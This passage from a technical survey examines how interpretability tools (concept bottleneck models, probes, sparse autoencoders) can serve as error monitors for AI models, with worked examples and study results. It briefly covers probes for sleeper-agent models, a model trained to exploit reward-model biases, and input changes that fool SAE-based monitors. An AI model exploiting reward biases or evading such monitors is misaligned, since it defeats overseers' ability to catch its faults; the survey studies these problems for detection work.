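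Planted failures may be easier to detect than natural ones because training gives the model a consistent second way of answering, linked to a particular kind of name. The Karpathy error had no such marker, and it involved some of the same features as a correct answer about Michael Jordan. But a planted failure can also be harder to detect if it changes the model only slightly. The misconception probe was modelled on probes that had detected "sleeper agents" (models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in their input), but it worked much less well here.

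Lindsey and colleagues examined a planted failure that posed a different detection problem. Other researchers had trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models, which score responses during training. One supposed bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. About 85% of the time, the language model added such a verse, although it had never been directly trained to do so.

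In one example, inhibiting features related to these biases reduced the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%, so the features influenced the behaviour. But the main feature was active in all 100 short chats that Lindsey and colleagues tested, whatever their subject, and in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. The feature could alert an auditor to a problem with the model, but a monitor that raised a warning whenever it was active would flag every conversation.

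## Methods that attach an uncertainty to each concept

In the case studies above, researchers had to work out whether a feature matched a concept and whether the model used it. A concept bottleneck model avoids much of this work. This type of classifier first predicts a score for each concept in a fixed, named list, then computes its final answer from those scores alone.

A bird classifier of this kind might score 112 properties, such as "grey legs" and "white underparts", and predict the species from those scores. A detector g turns the image x into scores ĉ = g(x), and a second part f, often a weighted sum, turns the scores into a class ŷ = f(ĉ). Training requires images labelled with both the concepts and the class. The scores are part of the model's own computation, so a wrong score is an error in the model rather than in a probe. People can also intervene by overwriting a score they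 think is wrong and recomputing ŷ with f. ORCA, the failure detector described earlier, also uses named concepts, but it reads them from CLIP, a model that was not built around them.

A plain bottleneck model gives one number per concept. A score of 0.5 for "black seeds" could mean that a hand covers the seeds, or that the model has rarely seen fruit like this. Several methods therefore add a second number that indicates how much to trust the score.

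### A distribution for each concept

*Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) addresses training images whose concept labels don't match what is visible. To save work, researchers usually give all images of a class the same concept labels, so a photo can have the label "white belly" even when the belly is out of view. Random cropping during training hides more of the concepts.

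Their model, ProbCBM, represents each concept by a normal distribution over points in a small space, with a mean and a variance for every dimension. Training also places two anchor points in that space, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent". The model draws several points z from the distribution, computes

p = σ(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖))

for each, where a is a positive number set in training, and averages the results to get the concept score. Suppose the space has one dimension, the anchors are at 1 and −1, and a is 2. For a sharp photo of a cut watermelon, the points drawn for "black seeds" are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the score is 0.91. For a blurred photo they are −0.2, 0.6 and 1.4. The centre is the same, but the score drops to 0.74. ProbCBM reports the spread, calculated from the variances, as the uncertainty of the concept.

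The spread in the concept points makes the final answer uncertain too. The class depends on a weighted sum of the points, so each concept's variance is multiplied by the square of its weight. If "black seeds" has a weight of 2, "red flesh" has a weight of 0.5 and both have a variance of 0.5, the seeds contribute 2 to the variance of the sum and the flesh contributes 0.125. The model's uncertainty about the fruit therefore comes much more from the seeds than from the flesh.

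### Counting evidence for and against

The evidential version replaces the normal distribution with a Beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1, so it can describe a probability directly. *Evidential Concept Embedding Models* describes evi-CEM, a skin-disease model that outputs two numbers for each concept, α for evidence that it is present and β for evidence that it is absent. Both are at least 1. The concept's score is α/(α + β), and its uncertainty is 2/(α + β), which equals 1 when there is no evidence either way.

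Suppose the model gives "plaque" (a raised patch of skin) and "scale" (flaking) the same score on one photo, but on different amounts of evidence:

| | Plaque | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | 4 and 1 | 80 and 20 |
| Score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Uncertainty | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Middle 90% of the distribution | 0.47–0.99 | 0.73–0.86 |
| Score after adding 2 to β | 0.57 | 0.78 |

If the scores are calibrated, both concepts have the same 20% chance of being absent, even though "scale" has the lower uncertainty. The uncertainty measures how concentrated the predicted distribution is around 0.8. A monitor that checked only the uncertainty would therefore accept "scale", even though the concept would be absent in one case in five. The network also computes α and β as activations, not by counting training images, so they can be badly wrong on an unfamiliar photo.

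Gao and colleagues tested evi-CEM on photos in which dermatologists had labelled 22 concepts. Its average AUROC for the concepts was 80.5 out of 100, compared with 74.6 for ProbCBM and 69.2 for a plain bottleneck model. Its diagnoses were about as good as the plain model's. The diagnoses improved faster when the researchers corrected the most uncertain concept values first than when they corrected them in random order. But random order is an easy baseline. A plain model can also rank its concepts by how close each score is to 0.5, and a comparison with that ranking would show whether the Beta distribution adds anything.

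A high uncertainty also does not show whether the model or the labels are at fault. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) uses the same uncertainty value from the same model to look for mistakes in the dermatologists' labels.

### Confidence about things that are hard to see

A model's uncertainty about "white belly" should go up when the bird's belly is hidden. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on bird photos. It compares ProbCBM with a plain bottleneck model and with one trained by the paper's own method, CPO, which is less sensitive to wrong concept labels. For the plain and CPO models, uncertainty is calculated from the concept's score c alone, as 4c(1 − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is 0.5.

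ProbCBM often reported low uncertainty for concepts that were visibly unclear. For one bird labelled "multi-coloured tail pattern", the plain model gave the concept a score of 0.50 and an uncertainty of 1.00, while ProbCBM gave it 0.00 for both, which is a confident error if the label is right.

Penaloza and colleagues then covered random parts of many photos. Uncertainty tended to rise in the plain and CPO models, but in ProbCBM it hardly changed and seemed to fluctuate at random. This conflicts with the original ProbCBM paper, in which Kim and colleagues report that the model's uncertainty rises when images are altered to make concepts ambiguous. Training may explain some of the difference, because Penaloza and colleagues mostly trained ProbCBM's two parts together, while Kim and colleagues trained them separately. The covered area can also miss the relevant part of the bird, but that affects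 all three models equally.

I find the result plausible because ProbCBM's training rewards accurate scores and keeps the variances from shrinking to zero, but never directly compares the spread with whether the concept was wrong. The spread still has some use in choosing which concepts to correct. On a dataset of animals, after about eight corrections, correcting ProbCBM's most uncertain concepts first gave better results than doing the same with the CPO models.

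### Letting related concepts correct each other

Uncertainty estimates are more useful if the model can use them to correct its concept predictions. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the concepts it predicts with low uncertainty to revise those it predicts with high uncertainty. The model predicts a Beta distribution for each concept, and training explicitly pushes uncertainty up for wrong predictions and down for correct ones. The model also learns how strongly each pair of concepts tend to occur together, how strongly one implies the other, and how strongly they exclude each other.

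At each step, the related concepts propose a value q for a concept whose current score is p, and the model updates

p ← p + δ r g (q − p).

Here δ is a step size, g grows with the amount of evidence from related concepts, and r is larger when the concept is uncertain or far from a well-supported proposal. Suppose "black seeds" has a score of 0.1 and high uncertainty, but the proposal based on "red flesh" and "striped rind" is 0.9. With δ = 0.5, r = 0.8 and g = 0.6, the score rises to 0.29 after one step, and if those values stay the same it passes 0.5 after three. Concepts that are uncertain or differ from their reliable neighbours get less weight in the proposal. The final score also keeps some of the original value when the original was confident and the related concepts provided little evidence.

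Sui and colleagues tested ReCBM on white blood cells, birds and artificial data. They corrupted between 0% and 100% of the concept scores, either setting them to a neutral 0.5 (missing) or to the opposite answer (flipped). These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over all levels of corruption and the three datasets:

| Model | Concepts, missing | Final answer, missing | Concepts, flipped | Final answer, flipped | Average |
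|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCBM | 86.6 | 73.7 | 76.0 | 57.6 | 73.5 |
| ProbCBM | 64.7 | 68.8 | 50.1 | 30.1 | 53.4 |
| Plain, both parts trained together | 58.6 | 70.5 | 50.1 | 28.6 | 52.0 |

Much of ReCBM's resistance to concept errors comes from its use of uncertainty. With half the blood-cell concepts flipped, its final answers were right 76% of the time. When every concept could influence every other regardless of uncertainty, that fell to 15%, about as low as with no relations between concepts.

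But whenever the researchers corrupted a score in this test, they also set its uncertainty to the maximum, so ReCBM received the locations of the errors, which a real monitor would have to find. Most of the competing models cannot use such a flag. The results show that ReCBM can repair flagged errors, but not that its own uncertainty would flag them. In another experiment, the researchers flipped half the scores and flagged a growing share of the flipped ones, without supplying the correct values. Accuracy rose with the share flagged, so a person who can tell that a score is dubious could still help without knowing the correct value.

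Natural errors may also be harder to correct than random ones. If poor lighting distorts several related concepts at once, each wrong value will make the others seem correct. A yellow-fleshed watermelon is an exception to the usual relations between concepts, so a model that is unsure of the flesh colour could wrongly change it to red.

### Hidden information in the scores

The case for bottleneck models assumes that a concept score carries information about that concept and nothing else. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows that this assumption can fail badly. The researchers trained a detector for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits that contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct label for both concepts was always "no". A second network then had to tell from the two scores whether the digit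 was odd or even. If the scores had carried no other information, it would have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

This is called leakage, and it happens because a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary of the concept. Even among images that are clearly not 4s, the score varies with what they show. A watermelon detector might give a frog 0.08 and a fire engine 0.01, and the second part of the model could use that difference to detect green. Leakage occurred even though Mahinpei and colleagues trained the detector first and separately, without using the final task.

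Training both parts together can make leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the answer depended on three independent concepts but the bottleneck had room for only two. A classifier given the true labels for those two reached an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third concept. Neither adding spare unlabelled concepts nor making the concepts uncorrelated prevented leakage. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 only partly helps, because a modest number of rounded scores can still contain a lot of information in combination.

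Leakage is a particular problem for uncertainty because intermediate concept scores are meant to represent it. A score of 0.6 for "black seeds" may mean that the seeds are hard to see, or it may carry information about something else. Leakage also reintroduces unsupported answers, in which the model predicts the right class without relying on the concepts it identifies.

### Changing the classifier on top

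One way to detect this is to give the concept scores to a classifier that has never worked with them. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train several bottleneck models independently on the same concepts, then connect the detector from model b to the classifier from model a. Their main measure is the loss of accuracy,

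Δ = (accuracy of a's classifier with a's detector) − (accuracy of a's classifier with b's detector).

If "grey legs" represents grey legs in both models, Δ should be close to zero. If each detector instead encodes information in a way that only its own classifier can use, the swap should disrupt classification.

On 200 bird species with 112 concepts, five jointly trained models averaged 70.7% before swapping and 70.2% after. That is a good result for bottleneck models, but these had full training on the concept labels. On artificial images of coloured shapes, the researchers reduced the weight of the concept labels in training:

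| Weight of concept labels | Accuracy with own detector | Accuracy after swapping | Concept scores that match the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With five classes, guessing gives 20% accuracy. The models in the bottom row classify almost perfectly even though their concept scores are no better than coin flips, and this can't be detected from their ordinary accuracy.

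Training one detector with five classifiers, each given a random part of the scores, makes a private code harder to develop. At a weight of 0.1, this raised the swapped accuracy from 26% to 49%. Penalising reliance on unreliable concepts raised the swapped accuracy slightly further but lowered accuracy on the birds by about two points.

Δ can be small even when the concepts are wrong. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. Every detector might then learn to respond to blue instead of wings, and swapping one detector for another would change nothing.

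The same set of detectors also gives an uncertainty for single images, based on how much the detectors disagree. For a photo of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five detectors gave "grey legs" scores of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The uncertainty is the entropy of the average score minus the average entropy of the individual scores, which here is 0.47 out of a possible 0.67 for five detectors. Four of the five detectors were very confident, so none of those four scores alone would have shown that the concept was uncertain. The model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird, and fixing "grey legs" at its average removed a good part of the disagreement about the species.

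Across the bird photos, disagreement about the species had a correlation of −0.46 with a correct answer, so it helps to predict errors. Disagreement about concepts closely followed disagreement about species. The paper does not report whether the concepts that detectors disagree on are also the ones they get wrong, which is the comparison that matters most here.

### Uncertainty about an explanation

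For a classifier without a bottleneck, researchers can estimate after training how much each concept matters. They score many images for a list of concepts, usually with a second model, and find the weighted sum of those scores that best reproduces the classifier's output. A large weight for "stripes" suggests that stripes matter to the "zebra" output. A Bayesian method from 2023 gives each weight a distribution instead of a single value and accounts for noise in the concept scores.

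The simplest case has one concept, standardised scores, and a prior and noise that both have a standard deviation of 1. The weight then has a standard deviation of 1/√(n + 1) after n images, which is 0.33 after 8 images and 0.10 after 99. A weight of 0.3 would mean little after 8 images but a fair amount after 99.

This uncertainty concerns the explanation, not the model's use of the concept. If a classifier treats every green striped object as a watermelon, we can establish with great certainty that it relies on stripes, given enough images, but it will still mislabel a green striped beach ball. Conversely, if stripes and green always occur together in the images, the explanation's weights for them will be uncertain even if the classifier never makes a mistake.

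### What carries over to language models

All the bottleneck models above start from a fixed list of labelled concepts, and nobody has such a list for everything a language model might discuss. Language models can write the labels, but they make mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) estimates how reliable each of these labels is and accounts for that in training.

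Another option is to supply the concepts and their uncertainties in the prompt. Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026), in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, gave language models lists of an image's properties, with or without a measure of how sure the source was about each one. Adding these uncertainties improved all three text-only models on birds, scenes and skin lesions, by 0.25 to 26.18 points of macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every class equally. The largest gain came from a test with only 80 images. The models did much worse when the uncertainties were attached to the wrong properties than when they were attached correctly, so they did use the values. But these uncertainties came from people or other models, and they did not track the language model's own uncertainty about its answer.

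Disagreement among five watermelon probes trained on the same layer of a language model would be a weak measure of the model's uncertainty. The five bird detectors were separately trained networks, so their disagreement was about how to recognise grey legs, whereas the five probes would all read the same activations. If the model has mistaken a papaya for a watermelon, the probes may all give the same wrong answer. Where they disagree, the uncertainty may be only in the probes and not in the model. A Beta distribution fitted to those activations would have the same limitation.

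ReCBM's relations between concepts look more promising, because they can be used to compare different parts of what the model represents. "Watermelon" implies "fruit", so a high score for "watermelon" and a low score for "fruit" would be suspicious even if both scores had low uncertainty. For named concepts, probes could supply the scores. Relations between SAE features are harder to specify, because the features have only approximate labels and many change when researchers retrain the SAE.

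## Tests of feature dictionaries as measuring instruments

Suppose a language model reads a recipe for watermelon salad and its watermelon feature stays at zero. The model may have missed the watermelon, or it may have recognised it and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) failed to show it. The reading is zero in both cases, so a monitor can't tell from it alone whether to distrust the model's answer or the SAE.

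This confound affects most of the warning signs described earlier. A faulty SAE could make a confident answer look unsupported by giving the concept a low score, or could produce a score that changes when someone rewords the sentence. How much this matters depends on how often SAEs err while the model is working correctly.

### Feature sensitivity

People usually judge a feature by the passages that activate it. Those passages cannot reveal misses, because a passage on which the feature stayed silent never makes the list. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for misses directly:

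1. They collected 15 passages that activate a feature and cut each one to about ten tokens on either side of the activating token.
2. They showed these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten new ones of the same kind.
3. They ran the new passages through the model under study and recorded the share that activated the feature. This share is the feature's sensitivity.

In their example of a watermelon feature, the passages mention watermelon sorbet and a watermelon-eating competition. GPT-4.1-mini was not given a written label for the feature. If it had been, a miss might have meant merely that the label was too broad, as with the "stop" feature described earlier.

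The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. They dropped those that were active fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and those that were inactive on more than a tenth of their own shortened passages. Most of the remaining features did well. But of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Someone who read only the activating passages would have had no reason to doubt these features.

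The obvious worry is that GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad passages. To check, Tian and colleagues had people compare single passages with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each passage came from:

| Passage | Number | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Real example that activated the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| New passage that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one "unrelated" |
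| New passage written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The failed passages were therefore almost as good as the real ones, which shows that the concept was present in the text. This doesn't show that the model recognised the concept, because Tian and colleagues did not look for it in the activations by other means. The model seems unlikely to have missed the concept in a sentence about a watermelon-eating competition. A miss is more plausible when the key word comes at the very start of a passage, before the model has any context. Around 30% of the new passages had five or fewer tokens before the key word, and features failed somewhat more often on these.

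The 82 failures are 6% of the interpretable features, and the true share is probably higher. The filtering removed four out of five features, including all the rare ones, which a monitor for a specific concept will often need. Some of the features that failed on their own shortened passages may need more context, but others may be unreliable. Across 112 smaller SAEs, Tian and colleagues report an average sensitivity of 0.83 before filtering and 0.98 after.

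Sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in the Gemma SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features are active, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs they tested. The filter removed 51% of features from the narrower SAEs and 79% from the widest, so the figures may understate the decline.

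Even with a sensitivity of 0.86, a monitor that treats a silent feature as a model failure could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a model misses the watermelon in 20 of 1,000 passages that contain one, and the SAE misses it in 14% of the other 980, which is 137 passages. The feature is then silent in 157 passages, and the model missed the watermelon in only 13% of them.

### Feature absorption

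One well-understood cause of low sensitivity is what Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. A wide SAE tends to split a broad concept such as mathematics into narrower ones such as algebra and geometry. This is harmless if the mathematics feature still activates on algebra texts, but they found that it often doesn't, because the algebra feature represents mathematics in those texts instead.

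The penalty on active features explains why. Let m and a be directions of length 1 for mathematics and algebra, at right angles to each other, and suppose that a passage about algebra produces the activations m + a. An SAE can reconstruct them perfectly in two ways:

| | Mathematics feature | Algebra feature | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | value 1, direction m | value 1, direction a | 2λ |
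| With absorption | silent | value 1.41, direction (m + a)/√2 | 1.41λ |

Training favours the second solution because it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of their k places for another feature, which helps them reconstruct the rest of the activations. The mathematics feature stays active on other mathematical texts, so its top examples look as they should.

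Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in an SAE trained on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only with another, as algebra occurs only with mathematics, the SAE's feature for the broader concept did not activate whenever the narrower concept was present.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for it in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words. One SAE feature seemed to represent "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short", while a feature for "short" did. This case is valuable because they could show that the model represented the letter and used it, and that only the SAE's "starts with S" feature had missed it. A linear probe on the same activations detected the letter, and the model could spell the word. Switching off the "short" feature made the model much less likely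 to name S as the first letter, but this effect disappeared if they first removed the part of the feature that pointed in the probe's direction.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active features. They count a case only if the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates, so their rates are probably too low. A later benchmark uses a looser score, which *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates with a feature that is active on seven of ten words starting with S. If other features account for the remaining three, the absorption is 30%.

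Concepts may not divide neatly into parents and children, though. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, repeated the first-letter task with 36 SAEs for the same model. In one SAE, the main feature for S missed 682 tokens that start with the letter. A feature for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them, but it was also active on "estanding", which doesn't start with S. The two features overlapped, and neither was a special case of the other. This was typical of absorbing features, and about half the tokens that activated them did not start with the relevant letter.

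Zhang and colleagues also found that absorption explains only some misses. Across SAEs, the absorption rate had a correlation of 0.95 with the misses that another feature took over, but only 0.15 with misses in general. Often the label was partly at fault. For each letter, they took the narrowest feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. The tokens that activated this feature roughly matched those starting with the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it represented something close to "starts with B" but not identical to it. Anyone who trusted that label would record errors that neither the model nor the SAE had made.

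### Rare features near the TopK cutoff

In a TopK SAE, a feature can also fail to activate because other features outrank it, as the watermelon feature did in the sentence about red flesh and black seeds. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when someone rephrases a text without changing its meaning.

They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted a feature as rare if it was active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, and as common if it was active on at least half. In an SAE with 12,288 features, of which up to 128 could be active at once, common features stayed active on 96% of paraphrases and rare ones on only 58%. To find the cause, Huang and colleagues varied the size of the SAE and the number of places separately:

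| Change | Sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|
| 32, 64 or 128 places | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 features | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Increasing the number of places made rare features less reliable but improved reconstruction, so someone who chose an SAE by its reconstruction error would have ended up with less reliable rare features.

Features just above the cutoff were the most likely to drop out. When Huang and colleagues grouped active features by their distance above it, the nearest group dropped out on 94% of paraphrases and the farthest on 0.6%. This distance predicted dropout with an AUROC of 0.73 at the layer they studied most, and 0.75 to 0.85 at six others. A monitor could calculate it with little extra computation and give less weight to features near the cutoff.

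Their repair adds a term to the SAE's training loss for each feature that is active on the original text:

loss = λ max(0, γ − (s − B)).

Here s is the feature's score on the paraphrase before TopK selection, B is a kind of average of the scores just below the paraphrase's cutoff, and γ is the amount by which s should exceed B. For a watermelon feature with s = 0.7, B = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the term is 0.3λ. It falls to zero once s exceeds B by 0.1.

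On texts not used to develop the method, the repair raised the sensitivity of rare features from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Rare features still dropped out on nearly half the paraphrases. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 points on a Qwen model, where rare features were already stable, and did not improve on Gemma.

These figures may not carry over to a monitor that reads single tokens, because Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each whole text before measuring sensitivity. Their results also conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider and rose with the number of active features. The two studies used different models, texts and selections of features, and most of Tian and colleagues' SAEs activate each feature when it passes its own threshold, instead of keeping a fixed number of features active. Until someone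 tests both methods on the same SAEs, it is hard to say which SAE size or sparsity a monitor should use.

Huang and colleagues do not settle whether a network stops representing a concept when a feature stops activating after a paraphrase. The paraphrase may change the activations only slightly, and other features may still represent the meaning.

### SAEs with random parts

All of this assumes that an SAE's features correspond to something the model has learned. Researchers usually support that assumption with benchmark scores, such as how well a single feature can pick out texts on a given topic. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether an SAE needs to learn proper features to get those scores. They trained ordinary SAEs and three handicapped versions:

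- In the frozen decoder version, each feature has a random direction that training cannot change, although the SAE still learns when to activate it.
- In the soft-frozen version, training can adjust each direction but must keep it close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.
- In the frozen encoder version, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and directions.

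The table shows the results on Gemma 2 2B for one type of SAE with 73,728 features. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature or the best five. The editing test copies feature values from one word to another, for instance to make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in but still output French as the language spoken there.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
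|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The handicapped SAEs come close to the trained ones, though Korznikov and colleagues overstate this slightly in saying that they match. The soft-frozen version comes closest on variance explained and editing, and the frozen decoder version comes closest on both probing tests, so no single version stays close to the trained SAE on every measure. Across all the models and layers they tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Still, the gaps are small for SAEs that lack much of what training is supposed to provide. Automatic interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen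 one.

Training can also move the soft-frozen version's random directions partway toward a concept. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given concept. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to the concept, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and that might be enough to represent the concept fairly well. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which limits similarity to the concept to about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Partial learning of directions therefore probably isn't the whole explanation.

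They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, and TopK recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The SAEs missed mostly the rare features. If a supposed watermelon feature doesn't activate, the reason may therefore be that the SAE never learned a watermelon feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar problem with real bird photos. Very few birds in the collection have purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for the feature matched to that concept showed any.

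These results show that good benchmark scores do not establish that an SAE has found the model's concepts. They do not show that trained SAEs have failed to find any, and Korznikov and colleagues explicitly limit their criticism to the evaluation methods. Researchers who search an SAE for features that detect errors should run the same search on a partly random SAE of the same size, because some of the tens of thousands of features will track almost anything. The image detector PLUS passed a test of this kind, since random SAE features gave it no gain, but most of the detectors described so far have not had one.

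### SAEs for random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the trained weights with random numbers, and trained ordinary SAEs on the activations. Another language model then labelled the features and used the labels to predict where each feature was active.

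For the larger untrained models, the labels worked about as well as they did for trained ones. When the model received random noise instead of words, the labels were barely better than guessing, so the scoring method could recognise features that had no pattern.

A random model has learned nothing about watermelons, but it still processes the word "watermelon" in the same way each time. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for that word, and a language model will correctly label it "watermelon". The feature would not activate on a sentence that describes red flesh and black seeds without using the word. Heap and colleagues found signs of this difference between random and trained models when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in later layers of trained models activated on a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly still activated on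 one or a few.

A high interpretability score therefore shows that a label describes when a feature is active, but not that the model has learned the concept or uses it. The range of tokens that activate the features suggests that SAEs do find more in trained models than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Anyone who wants to use a watermelon feature as a monitor should test it on texts that describe a watermelon without naming it.

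### Small changes to the input and side effects of steering

In the tests by Tian and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, the model's state may have changed along with the SAE's reading. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the SAE in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They searched for tiny changes to the input that would alter which concepts the SAE appeared to show, and succeeded in most of their scenarios while the language model's own activations hardly changed. They conclude that SAE readings may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing.

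These changes were chosen to cause the greatest damage, so the results do not show how often an ordinary typo would have the same effect. The results matter most where somebody has a reason to deceive the monitor and can choose the words the model reads.

A feature that responds to only one concept can still affect others when steered, which is a separate problem for experiments that steer features to find out what they do. In tests with four known concepts, Mueller and colleagues found that most features responded to only one. But when they pushed the best feature for one concept to five times its normal maximum, other concepts changed as well. With a TopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the effect on the intended concept was on average less than half the combined effect on all the others. When they pushed two features at once, the effects added up, so each feature had its own side effects and the two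 were not interfering with each other.

This does little harm to a monitor that only reads the feature, but it weakens steering as a common way to check whether the measured concept affects the model's output. If steering a "past tense" feature changes a model's answer, the cause could be the change in tense or a side effect on sentiment.

### When the whole pattern is enough

Supporters of SAE-based detection can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that detectors such as SAID, and the energy score for misspelt text, use many features at once and do not need any single one to be reliable. If the mathematics feature is inactive on algebra texts, the algebra feature is active instead, so the overall pattern still contains the information. Mueller and colleagues found that simple classifiers could recover all four of their concepts almost perfectly from the full list of feature values,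 even though each concept was spread over several features.

Using more features also makes random failures less harmful. Suppose ten features represent a concept and each is silent 14% of the time. If they fail independently, an average of 1.4 will be silent on each input, and the chance that all ten are silent is about 3 in a billion.

Korznikov and colleagues' results give this reply some support. In the table above, the fully trained SAE leads the best handicapped version by 3 points when one feature is used and by 5 points when five are used. The lead grew from one feature to five in three of their four comparisons on Gemma. Combinations also helped Zhang and colleagues match features to concepts. For photos of tench, a kind of fish, one ordinary SAE's F1 score rose from 0.45 with its best feature to 0.77 when five features all had to be active.

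The reply works best for consistent errors. Absorption happens in the same way each time the model processes text about algebra, so algebra texts in the reference data will show the same pattern as new ones. A detector that compares the two will not flag absorption as unusual.

The detector works less well when the pattern of active features changes for reasons unrelated to the model. If a paraphrase pushes several features below the cutoff together, their failures are correlated and do not average out. The distance from the reference data grows, and the detector raises an alarm even though the model has understood both versions. New combinations of familiar concepts can cause the same problem. For example, a watermelon carved into a swan could look like a poor example of both. In artificial data, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that some features that were active for each concept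 alone became inactive when the concepts appeared together. The effect was strongest with few underlying concepts and in narrow SAEs.

The reply also fails if the SAE has lost the information altogether. If the SAE never learned purple underparts, there may be no combination of its features that represents them well. The energy score partly accounts for this by including the reconstruction error.

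A score for the whole activation pattern, such as a correctness probe gives, does not show which concept the model misapplied. To claim that the model misapplied "watermelon", a researcher still has to trust a measurement of that concept.

### Separating the SAE's failures from the model's

Artificial activations give the cleanest measure of an SAE's own errors, because no model is involved and every error comes from the SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates them from 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in hierarchies, as algebra falls under mathematics. It treats each SAE feature as a detector for the known feature it matches best, and calculates how many of the detector's activations are correct and how many cases it misses. The error rates apply to real models only as far as the artificial data resembles real activations.

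For a real model and a concept with labelled examples, a linear probe can divide the blame. Suppose the watermelon feature is silent and w holds the weights of a watermelon probe trained on the same layer. The activations x are the sum of the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and an error, so

w·x = w·x̂ + w·(x − x̂).

The reconstruction is a sum over features, so w·x̂ can be split into each feature's contribution to the probe's score. In the "short" example, the feature for the word "short" pointed only about a fifth as strongly in the probe's direction as the main feature for S did. But it was about five times as active as the main feature usually is, so it contributed about as much as the main feature usually does.

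| Probe's score on the activations | Probe's score on the reconstruction | Likely explanation for the silent feature |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Other features represent the concept, for example through absorption |
| High | Low | The SAE has lost the concept |
| Low | Low | The model missed the concept, or the probe cannot read it here |

If the probe is right, the SAE's feature has failed in the first two rows. Switching off the contributing features, as Chanin and colleagues did, can then show whether the model uses the concept. They could do this only up to layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers, because by that layer the model had copied the information to a later token.

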